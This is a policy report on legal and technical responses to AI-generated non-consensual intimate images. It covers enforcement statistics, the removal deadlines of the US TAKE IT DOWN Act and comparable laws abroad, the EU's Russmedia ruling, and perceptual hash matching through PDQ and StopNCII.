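The first conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act came on 7 April 2026, almost eleven months after the president signed it. James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries, the Act's term for deepfakes, The Washington Times (2026) reported. He used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 models on his phone to make over 700 images for a website devoted to child sexual abuse material, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement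 is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026).

A federal court later sentenced him to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Most of that term must reflect the other charges, because the new offence carries at most two years for an image of an adult and three for one of a child. He had also threatened victims with violence. His case is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to someone whose only crime was posting one fake picture.

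South Korean police publish much fuller figures. They began a crackdown after the discovery in August 2024 of Telegram chat rooms where members shared fake sexual images of people they knew. The table combines results for the crackdown's first full year, from The Korea Herald, with those for its second, from 김. Every column except the last two also covers offences that don't involve AI, such as secret filming.

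| Period | Cases recorded | Cases solved | Suspects arrested | Deepfake cases | Teenagers among deepfake suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 4,413 | 3,411 (77%) | 3,557 | 1,553 | 62% |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | 4,411 | 3,267 (74%) | 3,430 | 1,168 | 59% |

Police solved about three-quarters of recorded cases, which is a good result and weakens the idea that they can never find these users. But that rate doesn't measure a maker's chance of being caught, because it includes only cases that somebody reports or police discover, and many of the people depicted never learn that an image exists. The figures also count arrests rather than convictions, and police detained only 148 of the 3,430 suspects in the second year.

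People who make these images can go undetected for a long time. In September 2026, police arrested a Seoul police officer who, over more than two years on the force, had allegedly made more than 400 explicit deepfakes of people he knew. Investigators found about 2,600 deepfakes in his possession (Jung, 2026, *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*).

### Young offenders and deterrence

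Teenagers make up most Korean deepfake suspects, and their share was even higher at the start of the crackdown. The Korea Times (2024) reported that of 506 people caught in the first ten months of 2024, 411 were teenagers or younger children, and 78 were too young to be criminally liable. In a typical later case, a high school student was accused of making and sharing fake images of three female classmates. Police referred the student to prosecutors, and the school's disciplinary committee ordered a transfer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (2026).

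Long maximum sentences do little to deter people who do not know about them. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) reports on a forum held in August 2026. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, said there that many young suspects treated the images as entertainment to share with friends and said they had not realised this was a serious offence. Other speakers wanted more education, partly because the juvenile justice system handles many of these suspects. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

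There is some evidence that the crackdown worked. Police recorded 1,176 deepfake offences from January to October 2026, 26% fewer than the 1,603 in the same months of 2025, and they credit the drop to tougher punishment and the wider government response. The count is not perfectly reliable, though. The same police release gives a lower total, 1,168, for a period six weeks longer, so the two totals must use different methods.

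A second official series rose instead. The Korea Communications Standards Commission, the regulator that reviews illegal online content, received 17,378 deepfake sex videos for review between January and August 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). That is about 2,170 a month, compared with about 1,320 a month in 2025 and 1,930 in 2024, when the scandal broke.

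Both trends could be real, because the police count cases while the regulator counts videos, which may include old material, copies and uploads from abroad. Casual offending by schoolchildren could be falling while a smaller number of persistent makers produce more videos. Alternatively, people may be reporting less to the police and more to the regulator. Neither series measures how many images people make, and there is no similar country without a crackdown to compare with South Korea.

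An earlier drop in reports to police, from 17.6 a day in the second week of September 2024 to 2.9 a day in late October, is even harder to interpret. September came just after the scandal, when publicity probably led many people to report older incidents, so the number would have fallen anyway.

### Who makes the images and who asks for them

Penalties would work better if a few people made most of the images, because police could then concentrate on them. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested whether this was the case on 4chan, an anonymous forum. They collected archived threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026 on one board where users ask others to make sexual images. The threads contained 80,366 posts and 49,874 images and videos.

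The researchers used software to identify sexual images made or altered with AI. They counted all 8,203 videos because over 98% of a random sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content. This gave a total of 24,105 images and videos. Much of the material came from open-weight models, so often no generation service had a record of the request.

The paper found 16,876 requests, 75% of them for images of people who were not celebrities. Most requests included an ordinary photo of the person. About 23% had a reply that the software could match to them, and the true share is probably higher because the matching relied on recognising faces. The paper concludes that users mainly target people in their own social circles. The data only partly support this, since a stranger whose photo was copied from social media would also count as a non-celebrity. Some of the people making images did ask requesters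 for the woman's name and how they knew her.

Cui and colleagues then identified 61 regular makers, or "active providers", whom they defined as people who used a name and posted at least five items. These users posted 4,981 items, or 21% of everything on the board. The top ten posted about 3,260, or 14%, and the most prolific posted 780.

The figures do not establish the paper's claim that the board depended on a small core of producers. About 91% of all posts were anonymous. The 79% of items not attributed to the 61 users could have come from a few dozen people or from thousands, and those 61 may have posted some of them anonymously. If police had stopped all 61, the direct effect would have been to remove about a fifth of the material.

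The indirect effect might have been larger. Active providers started the five threads with the most requests, and requests on the whole board peaked when the most prolific providers opened new threads. This timing suggests that providers create demand as well as meet it, although they may also choose to post when the board is busy. Seventeen of the 61 providers also gave others technical advice. Some offer to work for pay and give contact details on other services, which makes them easier to trace than an anonymous poster.

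People who request the images pose a different problem because there are so many of them. Requesting such an image of an adult is a crime in England and Wales, but the US TAKE IT DOWN Act does not criminalise requests. One board received more than 400 requests a day, while police across South Korea recorded 1,176 deepfake offences in ten months. This comparison is rough because one person can make many requests and the board's users live in many countries. But no police force could follow up more than a small fraction of that many requests.

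### Anonymity, borders and surviving copies

Police often depend on a foreign company to tell them who holds an account. Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to about 58% of them, The Korea Times reported. Cho wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps countries share evidence of cybercrime. South Korea was invited to join in 2023 but has not done so. Joining would help with companies based in other member countries, but much less with a site whose operators ignore the authorities, wherever it is based.

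An officer who joins a chat room undercover can gather evidence without waiting for the company that runs it. Korean police carried out 879 undercover investigations in the year to October 2026, more than three times as many as the year before, and arrested 877 people as a result. The method takes a lot of staff time, and it doesn't help when someone makes an image at home and never shows it to anyone.

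Delay is also a problem because the person depicted may find the image long after its maker posted it. In England and Wales, prosecutors normally have to start a summary case within six months of the offence. For several offences, including sharing an intimate image without consent, they now have up to three years from the offence, as long as they act within six months of having enough evidence, according to the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet.

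A conviction does not remove the image from the internet. Under the same Act, a court can order a convicted offender to delete the images, and must give reasons if it decides not to. The order can deal with copies the offender still controls, but not with those that strangers have saved. In the latest crackdown, Korean police destroyed the original files or shut down the service at about 70 illegal sites. The regulator says operators of sites abroad rarely comply with removal requests. It then asks Korean internet providers to block access, which leaves the image online for everyone else.

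## Removal after a report

In *Mapping the Burden*, a white paper on how platforms handle complaints, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) describe swift removal as the most urgent priority for people whose intimate images are online. Prosecuting or suing the person who posted an image rarely gets it removed quickly. Under notice and removal, the platform must take content down within a set time after a valid report, even if it does not know who made the image. But it has no duty to act until someone reports the image.

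### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act's process works

Section 3 of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) became enforceable on 19 May 2026, a year after the president signed the act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this section.

The duty applies to "covered platforms", meaning websites, apps and other online services that serve the public and meet either of two tests. The first covers services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, such as messages, videos or images. The second covers services that regularly publish or host NCII as part of their business, even if the operator chooses every item. Email and broadband providers are exempt. So are sites that mostly publish material they select themselves, such as a news site with a comments section. The Act sets no minimum size and extends the FTC's powers to nonprofit organisations, so a volunteer-run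 forum has the same deadline as Facebook.

It is less clear whether the removal duty applies to services that generate images. A chatbot that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it may not count as a forum for users' content, and the duty covers only images "published" on the platform. X, however, would now have to remove a nude picture that the @Grok account posted there if the person depicted sent a valid request.

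The image must also be legally intimate, which broadly means that it shows nudity or sexually explicit conduct. The FTC's guide for businesses confirms that images made or altered with AI count. Techdirt's article *Hey Platforms* says that pictures of people in bikinis or lingerie technically do not. Much of what @Grok produced in January 2026 therefore falls outside the removal duty, although a platform can still remove such pictures under its own rules.

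A valid request is in writing and has four parts:

1. the signature, which can be electronic, of the person depicted or someone authorised to act for them;
2. enough information for the platform to find the image;
3. a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that helps the platform to judge this;
4. contact details.

The Act does not require a police report, proof of identity or an account on the platform. After receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear. The word "known" is also ambiguous. It could cover only copies the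 platform has already noticed, but the FTC tells platforms they must search for duplicates.

A platform is not liable for removing an image if it acts in good faith on circumstances that make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful. This protection probably changes little, since Section 230 and platforms' own terms of service already defeat most claims over deleted posts.

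If a platform does not "reasonably comply", the FTC can seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act does not define what counts as one violation. Under the general law on FTC penalties, each day of a continuing failure can count separately, but the company must have known, or had good reason to know, that it was breaking the rule. If a platform ignored 200 valid requests and each counted once, the maximum would be about $10.6 million. The person depicted would receive none of this money, and Section 3 gives them no right to sue.

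### One report, hour by hour

Suppose a user posts a generated nude of a schoolteacher on a social network on Saturday evening. The teacher has no account there and learns of the picture from a colleague on Monday morning.

| Time | What happens | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 8 p.m. | The user posts the picture. | The platform has no duty yet. |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The teacher sends a link, a statement and her contact details, but forgets to sign the form. | The request is incomplete, so the 48 hours have arguably not started. |
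| Monday, 11 a.m. | The platform asks for a signature and she adds it. | The clock starts. The deadline is Wednesday at 11 a.m. |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | A reviewer sees that the picture is a nude and compares the face with her description. | The reviewer has only her word that she did not consent. The Act does not require more. |
| Monday, 5 p.m. | The platform deletes the post and four reposts of the same file. | The platform has met both duties, six hours after the valid request. |
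| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | One user posts a cropped version. Another posts a new fake made from the same photo. | Neither is an identical copy, so she has to report each one, and each report starts a new 48 hours. |
| Wednesday, 11 a.m. | The original deadline passes. | If the first post were still up, she could complain to the FTC. |

Although the platform in this example works quickly, the picture is public for 45 hours. If the platform took all the time the law allows, the picture would stay up for 87 hours. Online content gets most of its attention within about 30 hours of posting, according to *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). On that estimate, the picture has received most of its attention by 2 a.m. on Monday, before the teacher knows it exists.

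The missing signature delayed her by only two hours because the platform replied promptly. A slow or unhelpful platform could repeatedly reject incomplete forms without missing a deadline. The FTC advises platforms to give each request a tracking number and tell the person the decision, which would make repeated rejections easier to detect, but the Act requires neither step.

### Deadlines in Britain, the EU and India

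Britain has adopted the same 48-hour limit. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, adds it to the Online Safety Act, so Ofcom will enforce it. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the duty also covers search services, which must stop people from encountering a reported image through their results. This helps when the site hosting the image ignores complaints. A company that does not comply with a formal Ofcom decision ordering it to remove intimate images commits a crime.

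The duty may not yet be in force. Neither the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, updated on 19 May, nor Osborne Clarke's summary of 3 June gives a start date. Until the new duty begins, platforms must meet the Online Safety Act's older duty of swift removal.

The British law also somewhat reduces the number of reports a person has to make. Ministers must designate a registry, such as the Revenge Porn Helpline, to give internet companies information about known images, and they can appoint "trusted flaggers" to report images to platforms. The teacher in the example could then deal with one organisation instead of every site where the picture appears.

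The EU's Digital Services Act sets no fixed number of hours for removal. Hosting services must let anyone report illegal content electronically, and must decide on each notice in a timely, diligent and objective way. A host that ignores a precise notice can lose its safe harbour. The Act gives the person who posted the content more rights than US law does. The host must normally explain its decision to them, and all but the smallest platforms must offer an appeal. Platforms must also suspend processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones.

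India has the shortest deadline of the four. In February 2026 the government amended its rules for online intermediaries and cut the time for removing intimate or sexually morphed images from 24 hours to two, counted from a complaint by the person depicted or someone acting for them. A platform that misses the deadline risks losing its protection from liability for what users post. In the teacher's case, a two-hour limit would have brought the picture down by Monday lunchtime. But two hours leaves a person very little time to examine a disputed report, particularly at a small company at night, so platforms are likely to rely on software or delete whatever people report.

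| | Deadline | Rights of the person who posted | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48 hours | None in the Act | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| United Kingdom | 48 hours, start date unclear | Complaint to the platform | Fines up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue; a crime to defy an Ofcom order |
| European Union | No fixed time | Reasons, an appeal and outside dispute settlement | Fines up to 6% of worldwide turnover; loss of safe harbour |
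| India | 2 hours | Appeal to a government-appointed committee | Loss of safe harbour |

### What platforms do with reports

The best experiment on removal took place before X was subject to any of these deadlines. Li, Zhang and colleagues generated realistic nude pictures of people who do not exist, to avoid exposing anyone. They posted 50 of these pictures on X from ten accounts. Posing as the people depicted, they reported 25 through X's form for non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement, then watched all 50 for three weeks.

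X removed every picture in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the pictures in the nudity group and did not penalize the five accounts that had posted them.

A gap of 25 to nothing is too large to be chance, but the experiment covered a single platform in 2024, and the researchers deliberately kept the posts from reaching many people. It also cannot separate the effect of legal liability from other differences between the two channels, such as staffing or automation. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) gives the conclusion of the lead researcher, Qiwei Li: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't."

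That is a reason to expect the TAKE IT DOWN Act to help, since it attaches a legal penalty to the channel that X ignored. But only the FTC can enforce the Act's removal deadline, so the pressure on platforms depends on how seriously the FTC enforces it. A copyright owner can sue a platform directly, and US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes.

X's record on removal was also poor in early 2026. In January, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI about Grok, complaining, among other things, that X had failed to act on removal requests, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. The DC Attorney General's release, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*, noted that federal law would soon make honouring such requests compulsory.

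By the deadline in May, most large platforms at least had a reporting form. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May. Its reporters found a way to report a generated intimate image on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added an option that names the Act. On five of the 16, the reporters found no link for people without an account, although two of those five companies said they would provide one from 19 May. People depicted in these images may need such a link because they may never have joined the platform where the image appears.

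In a study published in June, Harlan and colleagues worked through the reporting steps on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. The platforms defined and categorised NCII differently, and several steps made the person reporting look at the image again. Most platforms kept a reported image visible while they considered the complaint. The researchers also criticise designs that hide a post only from the person who reported it, which can make her think it has been removed.

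*Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 people whose intimate images had been made or shared without their consent. They described reporting as hostile and opaque, and it often led to no meaningful action. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and the interviews took place before the deadline, but they suggest that some people give up. If so, a removal rate that counts only completed requests would make a platform look better than it is.

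Nobody appears to have repeated the X experiment since May 2026, though repeating it would be the most direct test of whether the Act has changed anything. It would also be fairly easy, because the pictures are synthetic and the original took three weeks.

### The FTC's first six months

In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, X, TikTok, Reddit and Discord, to remind them of their duties. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can complain that a platform has ignored a valid request or has no process for making one.

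A day later the FTC sent warnings to 12 nudification websites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In its template letter, the FTC (2026) told each recipient that staff had reason to believe the site was a covered platform without a removal process, and asked for a reply within 48 hours. The letter was not a formal finding, and no court appears to have tested the FTC's reading of the Act. A site that makes a fake and gives it to one customer may not have "published" anything. Even if the FTC is right, such a site could add a complaint form to comply and keep selling fake nudes.

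On 23 September the FTC was still asking the public for complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). In October the FTC (2026) sued the operator of a service that promised to help victims of sexual blackmail, but that case is about the operator allegedly misleading customers. By early December the agency did not appear to have announced a lawsuit or penalty against any platform for missing the 48-hour deadline.

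Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of cases is weak evidence either way about whether platforms are complying. Complaint figures would help, but the FTC does not seem to have published any, and the Act does not require platforms to report their numbers. Techdirt's article proposes that platforms publish how many requests they receive, how many they reject, how long removal takes and how many images they later restore. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell whether people are getting images removed or others are abusing the process.

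### Objections to the Act

Before the Act passed, civil liberties groups warned Congress about its removal process. Their main concern is that the Act has no counter-notice, a way for the person who posted the material to dispute its removal. Under US copyright law, a platform that receives a valid counter-notice must restore the material within 10 to 14 working days to keep its protection against claims by the user, unless the copyright owner goes to court.

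Copying that rule would be a mistake. A woman who could not afford a lawyer would see the image return after two weeks, and the harm from a second publication is hard to undo. The platform could instead keep the image offline while it considers an appeal. This would do little harm to the person depicted and give an adult performer a way to recover a lawful post. Platforms can already offer this voluntarily, and the EU requires something similar.

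The second worry is false reports. An ex-partner could target a sex worker's consensual pictures, or a politician's supporters could report an embarrassing but lawful image. The Act has no penalty for false reports. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and immunity for wrongful removal encourage platforms to remove everything. She is particularly concerned about trans people, sex workers and political speech. President Trump has told Congress that he will use the law himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

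Groups that support victims share some of this concern. Harlan and colleagues report that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for people affected by NCII, has called the process "highly susceptible to abuse". A large number of false requests would also delay genuine ones.

However, a removal request requires a signature and contact details, and the definition of an intimate image excludes most political material, so a reviewer can reject a complaint about a clothed politician in seconds. The serious risk is that false requests will lead platforms to remove consensual nude images. Copyright law already penalizes knowingly false requests, and a similar penalty here would discourage some abuse without slowing honest reports. It would have to apply only to deliberate lies, or it might deter people who are unsure whether they have filled in the form correctly.

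The Act exempts email but not private messaging services, and the FTC lists messaging among the services the Act covers. On an end-to-end encrypted service, only the people in a conversation can read it, so the company cannot look for an image or its copies. Digital rights groups fear that companies will weaken encryption, or scan pictures on people's phones, to avoid penalties.

The wording of the Act gives these companies a reasonable defence. A request must contain enough information to locate the image, the duty on copies requires only "reasonable efforts", and the FTC can punish only a failure to "reasonably comply". A company that cannot see messages could argue that acting on reports from members of the chat is reasonable. But the FTC or a court would have to accept that argument, and a small company may not want to take the risk. A sentence in the FTC's guidance could settle the question.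 In practice, the Act offers little help in private chats, because the person depicted is usually not a member and cannot identify the message.

Some sites will ignore the law. A site that exists to share NCII, with anonymous operators abroad, has no reason to answer a complaint or pay a fine. US authorities can go further than the FTC's letters. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized the domains of sites that published deepfake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). Seizing a domain makes a site harder to find, but operators who still have the files can reopen at another address. Britain's duty on search services would help because it works without the site's cooperation.

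These sites limit what the Act can achieve, but they are not a good reason to oppose it. A person's employer, family and classmates are most likely to see an image on mainstream platforms, which are also the most likely to comply.

### *Russmedia* and checks before publication

EU law may be moving towards a duty that begins before anyone complains. On 2 December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided *X v Russmedia Digital*, a case from Romania. In 2018 an unknown person had used Russmedia's classified-ads site to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photos and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it.

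Russmedia had done everything that notice and removal requires, but the Court held that the safe harbour for hosts did not protect it from a claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The advertisement contained information about the woman's sex life, which the GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary personal data, even when the information is false.

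The Court also found that Russmedia was a "controller", an organisation that decides, alone or with others, why and how to use personal data. The company published the advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms let it copy, distribute and modify them. As a controller, it had to make sure that publication was lawful in the first place. The Court therefore required the operator of an online marketplace to:

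- identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publishing them;
- check whether the person placing the advertisement is the person it describes;
- refuse publication if they are not, unless they can show that the person gave explicit consent or that another legal exception applies;
- take security measures to hinder other sites from copying the advertisement.

A fake nude of a real person plausibly counts as sensitive data too, since the Court did not require the information to be true. If the same duties applied to social networks, a platform would have to stop a generated intimate image at upload and ask the user for proof of consent, and the teacher's picture might never have appeared. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the GDPR also lets people claim compensation. A Romanian court awarded the woman in *Russmedia* €7,000, but another court overturned the award.

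It is unclear whether the ruling reaches that far. It concerned a marketplace where users submit advertisements in set categories, including some where sensitive data are likely. A social network handles far more posts, most of them unrelated to sex. But many social networks have terms as broad as Russmedia's and also make money from what users post, so the Court's reasons for treating Russmedia as a controller could apply to them.

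To check consent, a platform has to know who is posting and who is in the picture, which would end anonymous posting of nude images and require people to hand over identity documents. Platforms would also need software to pick out the pictures that need a check, and it would sometimes block medical photos or ordinary beach pictures. EU law forbids governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post. The Court considered that meeting GDPR duties does not amount to such monitoring, but a large platform probably could not find every sensitive image without examining nearly all of them.

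A narrower version seems more workable. Sites that specialise in sexual content could verify uploaders and the people shown, while general platforms could check only images that software identifies as nude. This would place the burden on the services where abuse is most likely, without affecting most lawful posts.

### What removal cannot reach

Removal does not help when an image is never posted. If a man only shows friends a fake nude of a colleague on his phone, she may be harmed even though no company published it. Indicator notes that many generated images circulate in private groups through disappearing messages, which the people depicted cannot see and so cannot report.

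Removal also cannot undo what happened before the report. By the time the teacher sends her form, her pupils and their parents may have seen the picture, and deleting it will not make them forget it. How quickly the platform acts matters less than how long it takes her to find out about the picture, and a removal deadline does not shorten that time.

The person depicted also has to do the reporting. Li told Hindi that survivors still have to search for the images, document them, send the reports, check the results and start again when the material reappears on a new site. AI makes this worse because someone can generate a different picture each time the platform removes one, and the duty to remove identical copies does not cover new pictures.

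Even an exact copy can be uploaded again after the platform removes it. If a pupil saved the teacher's picture on Sunday and uploads it a month later, the teacher will have to find and report it again unless the platform checks new uploads against the pictures it has removed.

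## Hash matching to stop repeat uploads

Hash matching lets a platform automatically compare the hash, or fingerprint, of each new upload with those of pictures it has already removed, and block repeats before anyone sees them. US law already requires a platform to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies of a reported picture, but only from its own service. If platforms share their hashes, one report can protect the person pictured on all of them.

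### How PDQ compares two pictures

The simplest kind of hash is an exact, or cryptographic, hash such as MD5 or SHA-256, which turns a file into a short string of characters. Identical files always produce the same string, and changing a single pixel produces an unrelated one. Exact hashes almost never match two different pictures by accident, but they miss many copies because social networks routinely compress uploaded pictures. The compressed copy looks the same but has a different hash.

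A perceptual hash records roughly how a picture looks, so similar pictures get similar hashes. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*, a guide to online child-safety measures, names Microsoft's PhotoDNA as a well-known example and PDQ as another. Facebook published PDQ as free software, so anyone can see how it works. The documentation of one version on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of code for the Go programming language, sets out the steps:

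1. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 pixels on each side and discards the colour.
2. It blurs the picture and shrinks it again, to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
3. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail. The software keeps 256 numbers, a block of 16 by 16, which measure the strength of the broadest patterns.
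4. It finds the median of the 256 numbers and writes 1 for each number above the median and 0 for the rest.

The resulting 256 bits roughly record where the picture is light and dark, and are far too few to store a detailed picture. The software also scores how much detail the picture contains, so that a platform can ignore nearly blank pictures, whose hashes are of little use for matching.

To compare two hashes, the software counts the positions at which their bits differ, called the Hamming distance. The short strings 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. PDQ's specification recommends treating two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in 31 or fewer of the 256 bits.

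Accidental matches between unrelated pictures are far more common than they would be if the bits of their hashes were like independent coin tosses. In that case, two hashes would differ in about 128 positions, and the chance of their differing in 31 or fewer would be about 1 in 10^37. Real pictures vary much less, partly because thousands of people pose the same way in front of a mirror, for example. Only tests on real pictures can show how common accidental matches are.

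Researchers have tested PDQ and similar hashes on a million images, comparing the distances between unrelated pictures with the distances between a picture and its altered copies. The hashes generally work well on copies that have only been compressed and resized in reposting. They are less reliable when someone has changed the composition, and people who try to evade matching often can. Hash matching therefore works best against people who repost a picture without much thought, probably including most of the victim's classmates or colleagues who share it.

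### False matches and missed copies

If a platform receives 100 million uploads a day and its software wrongly matches one innocent picture in a million, it will flag about 100 innocent pictures every day. The platform can reduce that number by lowering the distance at which two pictures count as a match, but will then miss more real copies. The table uses invented figures to show the trade-off, assuming that 1,000 of the day's uploads are copies of listed pictures.

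| Setting | Error rate | Innocent pictures flagged per day | Copies caught, out of 1,000 | Share of flagged pictures that are copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 700 | 99.9% |
| Medium | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| Loose | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 960 | 49% |

Engineers call the share of copies caught "recall" and the share of flagged pictures that are copies "precision". Moving from the medium to the loose setting catches 60 more copies but also flags 900 more pictures that are not copies. If a moderator spends 30 seconds on each flagged picture, the change adds eight hours of work a day, which a large company can easily staff. If software deletes every flagged picture and suspends the account, it wrongly penalizes 900 more people a day.

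Precision also depends on how common listed copies are. If only ten of the day's uploads were listed copies, the medium setting would catch nine of them and still flag about 100 innocent pictures, so more than 90% of its flags would be wrong. Listed copies are probably a larger share of uploads on a site that specialises in sexual content. But the innocent pictures there look more like the listed ones, so accidental matches may be more frequent.

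If the hash list doubles and nothing else changes, the number of false matches roughly doubles. With 2 million hashes on the list, the platform makes 200 trillion comparisons a day, and it can keep false matches to 100 a day only if it gets no more than about one comparison in 2 trillion wrong.

### StopNCII and Take It Down

A shared list raises a privacy problem, because few people want to send their intimate pictures to a stranger to be hashed. StopNCII, a free service from the British charity SWGfL, avoids this by calculating the hash on the person's own phone or computer. According to *How StopNCII.org Works*, the person selects a picture or video, and the device sends only the hash. The person then gets a case number and a PIN to check progress. Member companies look for matches on their own services, and each removes a matching picture if it breaks its rules on intimate images.

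Users of StopNCII must be over 18 and must have been at least 18 when the picture was taken. StopNCII's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, also asks them to confirm that the picture shows them nude, semi-nude or engaged in a sexual act, and that they still have the file. The charity cannot check these answers against the picture because it never receives it.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs a similar service called Take It Down for people who were under 18 in the picture. It has nearly the same name as the US act, but the service is voluntary and open to people anywhere in the world. Adults can use it for pictures from their childhood, and nobody has to give personal details to create a hash. Hashing on the device is especially valuable here because a child who sent the picture itself would be sending someone CSAM.

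StopNCII was protecting 2 million images at the end of 2025, almost twice as many as a year earlier, according to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). It had handled more than 785,000 cases since it opened in 2021. StopNCII's members included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, X, Bluesky, Microsoft's Bing, OnlyFans, and Aylo, which owns Pornhub.

Telegram, Discord and WhatsApp were not on that list. Google was also missing, although it had announced that it would start using the hashes in Search within a few months (O'Brien, *Google will use hashes to find and remove nonconsensual intimate imagery*). The absence of Telegram is a serious gap because Telegram hosted the chat rooms that prompted South Korea's crackdown.

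SWGfL did not report how many uploads the members had blocked. The 2 million hashes show how many pictures people were worried about, but a hash that never matches may mean that nobody tried to post the picture, that someone posted it on a site outside the scheme, or that the software missed it. To tell these apart, each member would have to publish how many matches it found, removed and rejected.

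Many victims probably don't use StopNCII. David Wright, SWGfL's chief executive, cites research suggesting that more than 369,000 women in the UK experience intimate image abuse each year. That is nearly half the number of cases StopNCII has handled worldwide in four years.

Videos are harder to protect than photos. StopNCII uses PDQ and PhotoDNA for photos but MD5, an exact hash, for videos, so it can miss a video that a platform has re-encoded. Different companies also use incompatible video hashes. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes how NCMEC and Thorn, a nonprofit that develops detection tools, rehashed more than 220,000 known CSAM videos so that Google and Meta could use the hashes. The project had hashed more than 784,000 videos by the end of 2025. Rehashing requires the videos themselves, which StopNCII never receives, so if its members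 adopted a better video hash, each victim would have to hash her videos again.

### Ofcom's 2026 measure

Membership of StopNCII was voluntary everywhere until Britain pressed platforms to use it or something comparable. In its *Statement* (2026), published on 18 May, Ofcom decided to add hash matching for intimate images to its codes of practice, which tell companies how to meet their duties under the Online Safety Act. The measure took effect on 30 September. A company can use a different method if it shows that the method is equally effective.

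The measure applies to services on which users can share images, and Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) sets out which ones. A service at high risk of intimate image abuse must comply if it:

- mainly hosts pornography;
- has more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK; or
- stores or shares files.

Large services, which Ofcom defines as having more than 7 million monthly UK users, must also comply if their risk is only medium. The law firm Wiggin notes that large general search engines have a similar duty. A general forum with half a million UK users falls outside the measure even if its risk is high, although the Act's other duties still apply.

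Covered services must check existing content within a reasonable time, and check new uploads either before UK users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. They should use perceptual hashes, or exact ones for video if their hash list doesn't support perceptual matching. The code lets each company decide how close two hashes must be to count as a match, balancing precision and recall based on how common the abuse is on its service and how many false matches it gets. The company must record its reasons and review the balance at least every six months.

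The hash list must be at least as good as StopNCII's. A company that finds an intimate image missing from its list should take steps to add it. This improves on notice and removal because a report to one service can then contribute to a list that others use. Meta has said it will use StopNCII to share the hashes of images it removes.

Early signs of compliance are mixed. In an October update, Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reported that staff had contacted 25 high-risk services and that several were installing StopNCII's system. Several others had blocked visitors from the UK, so the pictures remain available in other countries. Ofcom also opened investigations into two unnamed adult sites. No results were available by then, and the update does not show how many copies the measure has stopped.

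### The planned UK register

Some sites will neither join StopNCII nor respond to Ofcom. Internet providers block CSAM, but they say they cannot block these sites. The UK Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains why. Possessing CSAM is itself a crime, but the legality of an adult's intimate image depends on whether the person shown consented, which providers feel unqualified to judge. They also see net neutrality law, which limits their power to block traffic, as an obstacle.

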